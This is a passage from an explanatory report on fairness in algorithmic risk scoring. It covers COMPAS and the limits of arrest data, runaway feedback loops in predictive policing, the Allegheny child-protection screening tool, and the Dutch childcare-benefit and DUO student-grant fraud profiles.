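If *p* differs between the groups, *x* and *y* can satisfy both equations only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Everyone who will have the outcome then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, giving everybody the base rate as their score always meets all three conditions, but it doesn't help a judge distinguish between individuals. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also applies to human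 judges who estimate probabilities.

These results rule out equality on all the measures at once, but they don't mean, as people sometimes assume, that making a model fairer on one measure must make it less fair on another. A better model can improve several measures together. If a model had 80% precision and a 20% false negative rate in both groups, Chouldechova's equation would give false positive rates of 21.2% for Black defendants and 13.0% for white defendants. All the errors would be rarer than with COMPAS, and the gap in false positive rates would shrink from 21 percentage points to 8. COMPAS was much less accurate than this hypothetical model, and the proofs don't show how much of the gap in Broward County was unavoidable.

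### What a new arrest measures

The calculation starts from base rates, which are based on counts of arrests. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the people ProPublica counted as false positives may therefore have reoffended without being caught. An arrest also doesn't prove guilt. Wisconsin's corrections department reports that 43.7% of the people who left its prisons in the 2022 fiscal year were arrested again within two years, but only 28.3% were convicted again.

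Such gaps matter most if police catch one group more often than another. In an invented county, 600 out of every 1,000 defendants reoffend, whether they are Black or white. Police arrest 510 of the 600 Black reoffenders but only 390 of the 600 white ones. The recorded base rates are 51% and 39%, almost exactly those in ProPublica's data, even though the two groups reoffend at the same rate. A score calibrated against arrests would then understate white defendants' risk of reoffending compared with that of Black defendants with the same score. The Broward files cannot show how close the real county was to this one. Cost, the label used in the hospital model, had the same weakness as arrests.

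Arrests are also an input to the score. In ProPublica's analysis, defendants with more prior offences were more likely to get a medium or high score. A person from a heavily policed neighbourhood may have a longer record when scored and a higher chance of a new arrest afterwards, and this correlation makes the model look accurate.

The score can influence the outcome used to test it. Cowgill, whom Barenstein cites, found in the same Broward data that judges sometimes used the scores in bail decisions and that longer detention affected whether people reoffended.

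### How police records feed on themselves

Kristian Lum, a statistician at the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, and William Isaac tested what happens when a model is trained on police records of drug crime. Their study, *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), concerned predictive policing, in which police use a model to choose where to patrol rather than to score individuals. They first estimated where people used drugs in Oakland, California, by combining a simulated population built from census data with a national survey in which people report their own drug use. Estimated use was spread across the city and was roughly equal for Black and white residents. The drug crimes police recorded in 2010, however, were concentrated in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents.

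Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm that the company PredPol had published, and used it to choose places to patrol on each day of 2011. It mostly picked the areas where police had already recorded the most drug crime. Black residents would have been subject to these patrols at about twice the rate of white residents. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime in the places they visited, and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. Its predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already chosen.

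This was a simulation, and Oakland's police were not using the program. PredPol's founders objected that the company did not use the program to predict drug crime. The survey measures drug use, whereas police records also include dealing, which may be more concentrated in particular streets. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) analysed a randomised trial of real patrols in Los Angeles and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when the algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. Two of these researchers had helped to found PredPol. The trial compared the algorithm with existing police practice, so it could not show whether both were sending officers to the wrong places.

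Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the mechanism with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a neighbourhood. Every day, the police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood of that colour and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Let *x* be the share of balls for neighbourhood A, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that a patrol discovers a crime in A and in B. On an average day, the expected additions are:

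$$\text{A: } xa \qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1-x)b$$

If crime is equally common in both places, the balls arrive on average in the proportions already in the urn. A city that starts with 60% of its records from A will, on average, keep sending 60% of its patrols there, and new data will not correct the imbalance. If *a* is even slightly larger than *b*, A's share keeps growing until almost every patrol goes there. With discovery rates of 10% in A and 9% in B, patrols assigned in proportion to crime would spend 53% of their days in A, but in the urn model that share moves towards 100%.

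Ensign and colleagues propose a correction based on the patrol history. The more often police visit a neighbourhood, the less often a crime found there should add a ball to the urn. If a crime found in A adds a ball with probability 1 − *x*, and one found in B with probability *x*, the expected additions become *x*(1 − *x*)*a* and *x*(1 − *x*)*b*. The urn then settles at the true ratio of *a* to *b*. This correction requires knowing where the patrols went, but arrest records leave out the patrols that found nothing. Crimes reported by residents reach the police wherever officers are patrolling, so adding these reports to the model weakens the loop but does not remove it.

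### Are arrests for violent crime more reliable?

Drug arrests depend especially heavily on where police look, because there is often no victim to report the offence. A robbery or an assault usually has a victim who can report it, so Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, and Recidivism*, argued that arrests for violent crime are a more reliable label. They used both violent-crime arrests and all arrests to test a federal risk score on about 34,000 people. They found that Black people had higher average scores, but concluded that bias in the test did not explain most of the difference.

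The best evidence for this view compares arrests with what victims told the police. In *Race and the Probability of Arrest*, D'Alessio and Stolzenberg (2003) examined more than 335,000 violent incidents recorded by police in 17 states. White offenders had 22% higher odds of arrest than Black offenders for robbery, 13% higher for aggravated assault and 9% higher for simple assault, the opposite of what we would expect if police were quicker to arrest Black offenders. For rape there was no notable difference. This is good reason to doubt that racial differences in violent arrests come mainly from biased arrest decisions. But the study could include only crimes known to police, and more than half of violent crimes in the FBI's 2015 figures remained uncleared.

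A better label would not have ended the dispute over COMPAS. The tool has a separate score for violent crime, and when ProPublica tested it against arrests for violent crime, the false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Precision was 21% and 17%, so about four in five flags were wrong in both groups. Because the base rates still differed, at 13.9% and 9.1% by ProPublica's counts, the score could not perform equally for both groups on every measure. These figures are affected by the same sampling mistake that Barenstein found in the main data.

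### Risk scores in 2025 and 2026

COMPAS is still in routine use. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025) records 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the year to June 2025 and spending of about $1.16 million on the software. Staff use the risk level to help decide which programmes people enter, how closely to supervise them after release and how to respond when they break the rules. The department says that such assessments predict reoffending more accurately than judgment alone. Its undated presentation *COMPAS* states that the tool is not an "In/Out Decision Tool".

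Some reformers in New York want officials to rely on COMPAS more. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, by the Vera Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against mass incarceration, found that parole commissioners often refused release because of vague worries about public safety, even when these contradicted the prisoner's COMPAS results. For prisoners with low scores, unexplained human judgment may be a greater danger than the formula. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S1861* (2025) would require the parole board to use risk and needs assessments and, according to Legilist's *Relates to the use of risk and needs principles in parole decisions*, would let prisoners correct factual mistakes in their assessments before the board sees them. The bill was in a Senate committee in January 2026.

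Similar tools are widespread. Soon after Congress passed the First Step Act in 2018, The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained* reported that nearly every state and the federal system used some form of risk assessment. Nebraska's legislature has since ordered a review of the tools used by the state's prisons, parole board and probation service. Welch (2025) carried out the review for the state's corrections department and reported it in *Risk Assessment Study*.

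Michigan planned to start testing a new system in selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. It uses continuously updated data to predict violence by prisoners, and its predictions can affect their security level and access to education. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reports that officials expect the predictions to be about 30% more accurate, but that their announcement did not explain how they calculated this figure. Even a well-supported accuracy figure would not settle which risk rating an individual prisoner should receive. Castillo (2026), summarising new research by his team, notes that models with similar accuracy can give the same inmate different ratings. The team proposes choosing the lower rating when in doubt.

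## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

When someone reports possible child neglect to Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family's home. Since August 2016, screeners in the county, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a predictive model that scores the family from public records. If staff had followed the score alone, they would have investigated Black children far more often than white children, yet the racial gap in investigations narrowed after the county began using the tool.

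### How the tool scores a family

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect, so the score matters only for the remaining reports, which screeners can choose whether to investigate. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan analysed 79,725 such reports from 2010 to 2019 in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026). Of these, 29% alleged inadequate physical care, 22% alleged substance abuse by a caregiver and 11% alleged inadequate or no housing. Half involved a Black child, although only 13.5% of the county's population is Black.

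After taking the call, the screener checks the names against the county's databases and runs the tool. For each child in the household, the model estimates the probability that, if the county investigates, a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. According to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, with 800 possible features. The features describe the children, their parents and anyone accused of mistreating them, and come from records of earlier child-welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation, births, public mental-health and addiction services and, in some versions, benefits. Race is not a feature. A removal, like an arrest, reflects a decision by officials, so it is an imperfect proxy for harm to the child. The first version also predicted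 whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that label because repeat reports can have causes other than serious abuse.

The developers divided the estimated probabilities into 20 bands, each holding 5% of the children in their test data. A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5%, though courts remove fewer than half of the children with that score. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. If that score is 18 or more and any child is under 16, the screen shows a "high-risk" label instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the default. If the highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to dismiss the report. In all other cases, screeners see the number and decide whether to investigate. Investigators never see the score.

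### Whose records the county holds

The county's databases cover public services. A parent who gets treatment for depression through Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, leaves a record there, while a parent whose employer's insurance pays for a private therapist probably doesn't. The model's input for the second parent is then the same as for someone who never had treatment. A fairness test on the county's data cannot compare these two parents, because the data don't show that the second one was ever ill. Finding this gap requires knowing how richer and poorer families get their care.

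*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by Gerchick and colleagues, measured how such a record affects a score. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights campaign group, carried out the audit with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The county gave the auditors anonymised case records, the model's weights and three months of live data from early 2021. The auditors found people who matched on every feature the model used, except whether the alleged perpetrator had any history with public behavioural-health services. Those with the record scored up to three points higher, which can raise a score from 15 to 18, the level at which an investigation becomes the default.

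Public records also mark Black families more often. The audit counted how many of the households in the reports from 2010 to 2014 had at least one member with each kind of record:

| Record in the county's data | Households with a Black member | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |
| Time in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |

The model's features based on these records indicate whether a person has *ever* been in the system, so a parent who has been in it will always be counted, whatever they do later. A night in jail counts even if it led to no conviction, and enrolment in Medicaid counts even if the person never saw a doctor.

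Records that reflect poverty may still help to find children in danger, since Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that poverty is one of the causes of maltreatment. But because the records are incomplete, a family that pays privately for addiction treatment may get a score that is too low, and a screener who relies on that score may leave a child in the home without help.

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of the county's official documents, quotes an account of community meetings at which presenters reassured residents that the tool would use only data the county already held. The study treats this as a narrow answer to residents' concerns. It addresses the worry about new data collection, but the county's existing records covered poorer families more fully.

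### Testing other designs

In their 2017 report, the developers called one of their thresholds for choosing features "rather arbitrary". The ACLU argues that such choices amount to policy, and tested what would have happened if the developers had chosen differently.

It began with the rule that a household gets its highest child's score. The audit imagines a report about a five-year-old who scores 5 and has siblings aged 10 and 15 who score 10 and 18. The screener sees only the high-risk label, which comes from the teenager. This rule raises scores most in large families. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of children in the test data, so if siblings' scores were independent, the chance that a household with *n* children would include at least one such score would be:

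$$1-(1-0.15)^n$$

That is 15% for one child, 28% for two and 39% for three. The real increase is smaller, because siblings share many records. When the auditors looked at children's individual scores, similar shares of Black and non-Black families fell at most score levels. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households got the high-risk label, compared with 20% of other households. Family size doesn't fully explain the gap, because Black households scored higher on average than other households of the same size.

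The developers had mostly tested the model's accuracy on individual children, although screeners see one result per household. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later removed from home has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. When the auditors tested the model as screeners use it, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and wider racial differences.

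The auditors also retrained the model without some of its features. Removing either the juvenile-probation records or the "ever" features alone lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing both, along with the behavioural-health records, lowered it by less than 0.01. So the county could have left out the most contested records and ranked children almost as well. A claimant in a US discrimination case would need this kind of evidence to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

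Dropping features did much less to narrow the racial gap. Among households with five or more people on the report, the model recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Removing the "ever" features narrowed this gap only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. Families whose records included the removed data benefited most clearly. Removing juvenile-probation data, for example, reduced the share of affected families labeled high-risk by more than 10%.

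The audit tested the version in use in 2021. The county has since replaced it, but the ACLU believes several of the same design choices remain. The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received no reply when they published. The developers told the Associated Press that their work is transparent and their models are public. The county was willing to release its data and weights, which supports this claim, whereas the makers of COMPAS kept their formula secret.

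### Staff with and without the score

The county's main defence is that the alternative to the tool is unaided human judgment. The office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. Before 2016, screeners could look up the records the tool uses but had little guidance on how to use them. According to the county's review, they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. NCJA reports that Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, has said staff shouldn't have to make thousands of such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

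Staff also treated Black and white families differently before they had the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that screeners had investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. Among reports with the same risk score and similar allegations, the gap was still 6.4 points. After the county introduced the tool, the overall gap fell by 3.3 points, and the gap between similar reports fell by 3.1. The gap shrank most, by 65%, among reports with scores of 18 to 20.

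In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) instead used data from the tool's first two years to compare staff decisions with what would have happened if the score had decided alone. The gap between Black and white children was 9 percentage points with staff making the decisions, and would have been 20 without them. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this scenario is purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to work without people. The scenario still matters to critics who fear that a future government will automate the decision to save money.

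Both studies can be right, because the total gap has two parts. The first comes from the scores. If staff investigated every household with the high-risk label and no others, they would treat households with the same label alike, but on the audit's figures they would still investigate 33% of Black households and 20% of the rest. The second part arises when staff investigate Black families more often than white families with the same score. The high-risk default seems to have reduced this second part by making staff more consistent, while staff who disagreed with the score kept some of the first part out of the final decisions.

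Staff could correct the score because they had information that the model lacked, such as the caller's account. Some discounted a high score if they thought it mainly reflected a family's poverty. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) tested this judgment by studying cases in which a software fault in the tool's first year had made it display the wrong score. Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, better than the displayed ones. However, most of the displayed scores were close to the correct ones, so the episode provides little evidence of how staff would handle a large error.

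The county's review reports that even when investigation was the default, supervisors overrode it about a quarter of the time in the early years. In Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues' *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), transcripts of caseworkers' discussions show them ignoring mid-range scores and complaining that the tool lacked contextual knowledge.

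### How strong is the evidence of improvement?

Anything else that changed differently for Black and white families after 2016 could have affected the comparison over time. The overall gap in investigations also widened again in later years, although the improvement among the highest scores lasted. For removals, the researchers could use reports of abuse as a control group, because the county has to investigate all of them. They found that the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 percentage points, or 48%, but the drop was significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county.

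The county also commissioned evaluations from Stanford University. According to Cheng and colleagues, the first, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), found a smaller racial gap in investigations but possibly a larger one in accuracy. According to a summary of the second, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the gap fell by 32% for investigations and disappeared for removals, but neither change was statistically significant. The gap in cases opened for services fell by 92%, which was significant. However, the county had changed other policies at the same time, and the study period extended into the COVID-19 pandemic.

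A gap can also narrow because officials intervene more often in white families. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019), a campaign group, raised this objection to the first evaluation, pointing out that the difference in opened cases had shrunk because the county opened more cases on white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues' results partly fit this description, since they suggest that the tool brought more high-risk white families into investigations.

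Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the investigations were needed. The later study supports the county on this point. Cases in which screeners dismissed a report but a child entered foster care within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell from 21.7% to 17.8% of reports about white children, and from 24.8% to 20.2% of reports about Black children. These percentages are false positives as a share of reports, rather than false positive rates. Both measures also rely on the agency's own judgments about who needed protection.

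Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided this problem in *Better Together?* by using hospital records. They ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of social workers could consult the score for a random subset of families when deciding whether to investigate, and they consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. The total number of investigations hardly changed, but hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score freed staff to pay more attention to a family's structure and recent changes at home.

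Grimon and Mills's Colorado study is the strongest evidence that such a tool can protect children, because it measures harm by hospital visits for injuries, and the staff who decide whom to investigate don't decide who goes to hospital. It is weaker evidence about race, since only 4% of the children in the sample were Black. Staff with the score investigated low-scoring Black children less often, without a detectable increase in harm, but the narrowing of racial gaps in children's health was not statistically significant. The Colorado tool also had no default like Allegheny's, and Rittenhouse and colleagues believe that default produced much of the improvement in Allegheny. Grimon and Mills estimate that staff using the score were better than the score alone would have been at finding children at risk and at limiting investigations of Hispanic and low-income families.

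A second randomised trial, in Northampton County, covered 4,752 child referrals. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) found that giving supervisors the score reduced later reports of maltreatment and did not detectably widen racial disparities. Access to the score also increased foster-care placements among the children with the highest predicted risk. As with COMPAS, a score can therefore affect the outcome used to test it.

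### What screeners and parents said

The county's review describes a 2022 study by Kawakami and colleagues, who interviewed Allegheny's screeners and found that they didn't know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. The screeners' judgment reduced the racial gap, but they were partly guessing at what they needed to correct. Some reran the tool with slightly different details to see how the score changed, and *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) notes that they turned this into a shared "game". Some felt under pressure to follow the score, or thought that managers discounted their feedback.

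Parents raised harms that an accuracy table would not show. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), by Stapleton and colleagues, draws on seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, social workers and lawyers. Participants said that predictive tools extended surveillance and made child-welfare agencies seem more punitive than supportive. They wanted affected families to have more say, and thought money would do more good if families received it directly. An accuracy table counts a mistaken investigation as one false positive, regardless of its effect on the family. Cheng and colleagues quote an acknowledgement in the tool's documentation that an investigation can harm a family.

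The county replies that these concerns "did not appear justified". It says that nobody had shown the participants the evidence of narrower racial gaps, and that some of their complaints were about the child-welfare system as a whole. The first point is a fair response to the complaint that the tool increases racial bias. But better targeting doesn't address a parent's objection to an agency treating poverty as a reason for surveillance.

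It is also not clear that parents had much influence before the tool's launch. The county says it sought the community's views, including at six meetings about the project. But *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* finds that the stakeholders named in the county's process evaluation were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family-court judge, and did not include parents who had been through an investigation.

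### The tool in 2026

The county was still using the tool in October 2026. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", although the model predicts removal from home. Los Angeles County and several counties in Colorado have introduced similar tools. Oregon stopped using one because of concerns about its effect on Black families.

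In January 2023, the Associated Press (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was examining Allegheny's tool for possible discrimination against people with disabilities. Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, had filed a complaint with the department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. The department does not appear to have announced an outcome.

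## Fraud checks on Dutch parents and students

Two Dutch government agencies scored people to decide whom to check for benefit fraud. The tax office, which pays childcare benefits, scored applicants partly on whether they were Dutch citizens. The Education Executive Agency (DUO), which pays student grants, scored students only on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address. Yet in 2014 DUO was about six times as likely to choose a student with a non-European migration background for a home visit as a student of Dutch origin.

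### The childcare-benefits affair

In 2021 the Dutch childcare benefit covered up to 96% of costs for parents on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. The tax office pays it in advance, calculates the exact entitlement afterwards and asks parents to return any excess.

In 2013 the tax office began using a model to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. As Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains, one feature was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it got higher scores. The model was also self-learning, meaning it kept adjusting its formula as new cases came in. Officials investigated high-scoring applications but couldn't see what had produced the scores.

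Amnesty International took many of its details from a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority into the tax office's use of nationality. The authority found that payments stopped as soon as the model selected an application, and that the official who reviewed it could label the parent a fraudster however small the error. A missing signature on a childcare contract could cost a family all the benefits it had received, often tens of thousands of euros. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the tax office assumed intent or gross negligence and refused repayment in instalments. These rules hurt poorer parents most, because they had received more and so owed more. The tax office also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases.

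The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Amnesty International concluded that the model amounted to racial profiling, but did not blame it for all the harm. Removing nationality from the model would have changed whom the tax office investigated, but a parent selected for another reason could still have lost their whole childcare benefit over a missing signature.

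By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received €30,000 or more. Amnesty International objected that the compensation scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination. Redress was still causing disputes in July 2026, when DutchNews.nl's page *Childcare benefits scandal* listed stories about families "shocked" by repayment demands and about families offered €5,000.

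Anyone who saw the tax office's list of features could have spotted the problem, whereas DUO's list would have looked harmless. But parents, journalists and oversight bodies could not get meaningful information about the tax office's model.

### How DUO scored students

Dutch students receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents. In 2024 a vocational college student got €296.51 a month if living away from home and €90.85 if living at home. Some students claim the higher amount while still living with their parents, and after a newspaper reported on this in 2009, the government tightened the law. From December 2011, DUO could send inspectors to students' homes unannounced and fine those it judged to have abused the grant. It also only had to show it was "plausible" that a student did not live at the registered address, whereas before it had to prove that the student lived with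 their parents.

To choose whom to visit, DUO used a risk profile from 2012 until June 2023. Its developers wrote the rules by hand, relying on experience instead of training a model on past records. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, give the full formula:

$$\text{score} = \text{education factor} \times (\text{age-and-distance points} + \text{adjustment})$$

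The education factor was 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational college, 1.1 for the two upper levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Age and distance together gave between 5 and 120 points, with more for younger students and for those closer to their parents. The adjustment added up to 30 points for some students over 20, depending on their age and address history. Without it, students aged 21 or 22 got these scores:

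| Distance to parents | Vocational, levels 1–2 | Vocational, levels 3–4 | Higher professional | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same postcode | 126 | 116 | 105 | 84 |
| Up to 1 km | 102 | 94 | 85 | 68 |
| 1–2 km | 90 | 83 | 75 | 60 |
| 2–5 km | 78 | 72 | 65 | 52 |
| 5–10 km | 66 | 61 | 55 | 44 |
| 10–20 km | 36 | 33 | 30 | 24 |
| 20–50 km | 24 | 22 | 20 | 16 |
| Over 50 km | 18 | 17 | 15 | 12 |

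A score of 60 or more counted as high risk, and 80 or more as very high. A 21-year-old living 7 km from their parents was therefore high risk at vocational college and medium risk at university. If DUO did not know where the parents lived, the student scored zero and went into a separate "unknown risk" category.

DUO staff then chose students from the list to visit, starting with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), they looked for students who lived close to their parents, with relatives or in crowded homes, and passed over those who lived alone or in student housing. Living close to their parents could therefore count against students twice, first in the score and again in the selection. Living with a brother or an aunt also counted as a warning sign, although the law entitles such students to the higher grant (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

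### Who attends vocational college and who lives near family

DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias, to examine the profile. The national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, records where people and their parents were born. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used the office's figures to check how strongly each feature was associated with a non-European migration background, meaning that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. In 2014, 22% of students with the higher grant had this background.

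Education was the strongest indicator of migration background. Students with a non-European migration background made up 63.3% of grant recipients at the lower levels of vocational college, but 13.2% at university. Dutch schools sort children into tracks at about the age of 12, partly on a teacher's assessment. Amnesty International cites research showing that pupils with a non-European migration background more often start in a track below their abilities.

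Distance from parents was also associated with migration background. Among recipients living within a kilometre of their parents but at a different postcode, over 40% had a non-European migration background, compared with 11.1% of those more than 50 km away. Children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents tend to live closer to their parents than other young people do. Access to housing may contribute to this pattern. Current tenants often interview applicants for student rooms, and Amnesty International cites research showing that students from racialized groups have more difficulty passing these interviews.

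Age had the opposite effect, because the profile gave older students fewer points and 43.2% of the oldest group, aged 25 to 50, had a non-European migration background. Many students who start in a lower track take longer to reach higher education because they earn one diploma after another. But the effect of age did not cancel out the effects of education and distance.

The features also overlapped. At the lower levels of vocational college, the share of students with a non-European migration background hardly depended on distance. It was 57.5% among those living within a kilometre of their parents and 53.5% among those living more than 50 km away. Removing distance from the formula would therefore have left much of the link with migration background in place.

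### How the harm came to light

According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, DUO knew in 2010, before it introduced the profile, that its staff mainly chose vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch for checks. It did not investigate further or change the profile. A few years later it noticed "a certain bias" in the reports of the outside inspectors who made the visits, and apparently did nothing about that either.

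In 2023 journalists from the Higher Education Press Agency, the investigative platform Investico and the youth programme NOS op 3, among others, asked 32 lawyers about the students they had represented against DUO. Of these 376 students, 367 had a migration background. Students who had found a lawyer may not have been representative of everyone DUO had visited, but the imbalance was too large to ignore. The journalists also reported that DUO had accused almost 10,000 students in about a decade. More than 6,000 had objected, one in five successfully, and students had won a quarter of nearly 1,500 court cases.

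The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped the use of the profile in June 2023, ordered DUO to select students at random and commissioned an inquiry from the consultancy PwC. PwC had no data on individual students' backgrounds, so it used indirect evidence. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch' names targeted* reports that the ministry admitted visits were more likely for students with surnames that did not sound Dutch and in neighbourhoods where many residents had a migration background. This evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because a student in such a neighbourhood may have Dutch parents, and a surname may not show where a student's mother was born. PwC concluded that the checks had very likely affected students with a migration background disproportionately, and on 1 March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination.

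### Testing for bias with aggregate statistics

Statistics Netherlands could supply the missing data on origin without giving anyone a list of students by origin. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* describes the exchange. DUO sent the statistics office each student's citizen number, features and risk category, whether it had selected the student, and what the visit had found. The office combined these records with its own data on origin and returned only counts for groups, rounded to the nearest ten. Across five years, Algorithm Audit requested figures on 1,401 groups covering more than 300,000 students. It could then compare the make-up of each stage of the process with that of all grant recipients. The main figures covered every recipient on a given date, so the differences could not be sampling noise.

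Algorithm Audit's counts and ratios for 2014 imply approximately these rates:

| Share of all grant recipients in the group | Non-European migration background | Dutch origin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as high or very high risk | 28% | 14% | 2.0 |
| Selected for a visit | 3.2% | 0.5% | 6.2 |
| Visited, no misuse found | 1.3% | 0.4% | 3.0 |

The profile failed demographic parity, and the manual selection tripled the disparity. Even among students the profile had placed in the high-risk group, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European migration background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It noted that instructions such as skipping student houses could have had this effect, but did not investigate the cause. The last row of the table shows the false positive share, the measure Amsterdam chose for its welfare model.

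A test of the 2019 scores alone could easily have missed the problem. That year, students with a non-European migration background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to be in the high-risk group (a ratio of 0.9), but DUO still selected them for visits 3.6 times as often. The students with a non-European background included two groups with very different scores. Many of those born outside Europe, including refugees, had parents whose address DUO did not know, so they fell into the "unknown" category. Students born in the Netherlands to parents from outside Europe remained heavily over-represented among the high scores, much as in 2014. An auditor had to know why a parent's address might be missing in order to look for this split.

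### What a finding of misuse meant

DUO could defend itself with the same data. Algorithm Audit's counts for 2014 imply that about 60% of visits to students with a non-European migration background found misuse, against about one in six visits to everyone else. Judged by precision, the share of visits that found misuse, DUO visited too many of the other students.

But the label was DUO's own decision, made under the low standard of proof. One former student, whom Amnesty International calls Maureen, lived with her grandmother in Rotterdam. Inspectors came five days before she left for an internship in Curaçao and found few of her belongings, because she had already taken her suitcases to her mother's house. DUO decided that she did not live with her grandmother and reclaimed €3,500. Another, Mohammed Elazizi, had moved in with his uncle to help care for his grandmother. He was also studying,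 doing an internship and driving a taxi. Three neighbours told inspectors that they had never seen "a student" at the address. DUO withdrew his higher grant and fined him. A court upheld the withdrawal because it was plausible that he lived elsewhere, but cancelled the fine, which required stronger evidence.

DUO first recorded both cases as successful detections. Its selection criteria sent inspectors to students who live with relatives. These students are especially easy to accuse wrongly, because they may have few possessions of their own and may not match a neighbour's idea of a student.

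The education ministry argues that the profile worked about ten times better than chance. DUO found misuse in 3.6% and 3.8% of cases in random samples from 2014 and 2017, and in 38.9% and 35.3% of cases selected with the profile in 2014 and 2019. This is evidence that the selection process favoured cases that DUO would judge to be misuse, since the random samples also came from the years before the rules on evidence changed. The comparison doesn't show how many of those judgments were right. After June 2023, DUO selected cases at random and let students submit further information after a visit, and it withdrew the higher grant in only 0.54% of investigated cases. The student population had also changed by then, so the better procedure may not account for the whole drop.

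Algorithm Audit could not establish whether students with a non-European migration background misuse the grant more often than other students. The random samples were too small to compare the groups, and the other records depend on whom DUO chose to visit. Algorithm Audit describes this as a magnifying-glass effect, in which DUO finds more misuse in the groups it checks more, much as police record more crime where they patrol more. It did find that DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin.

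### Legal findings and compensation

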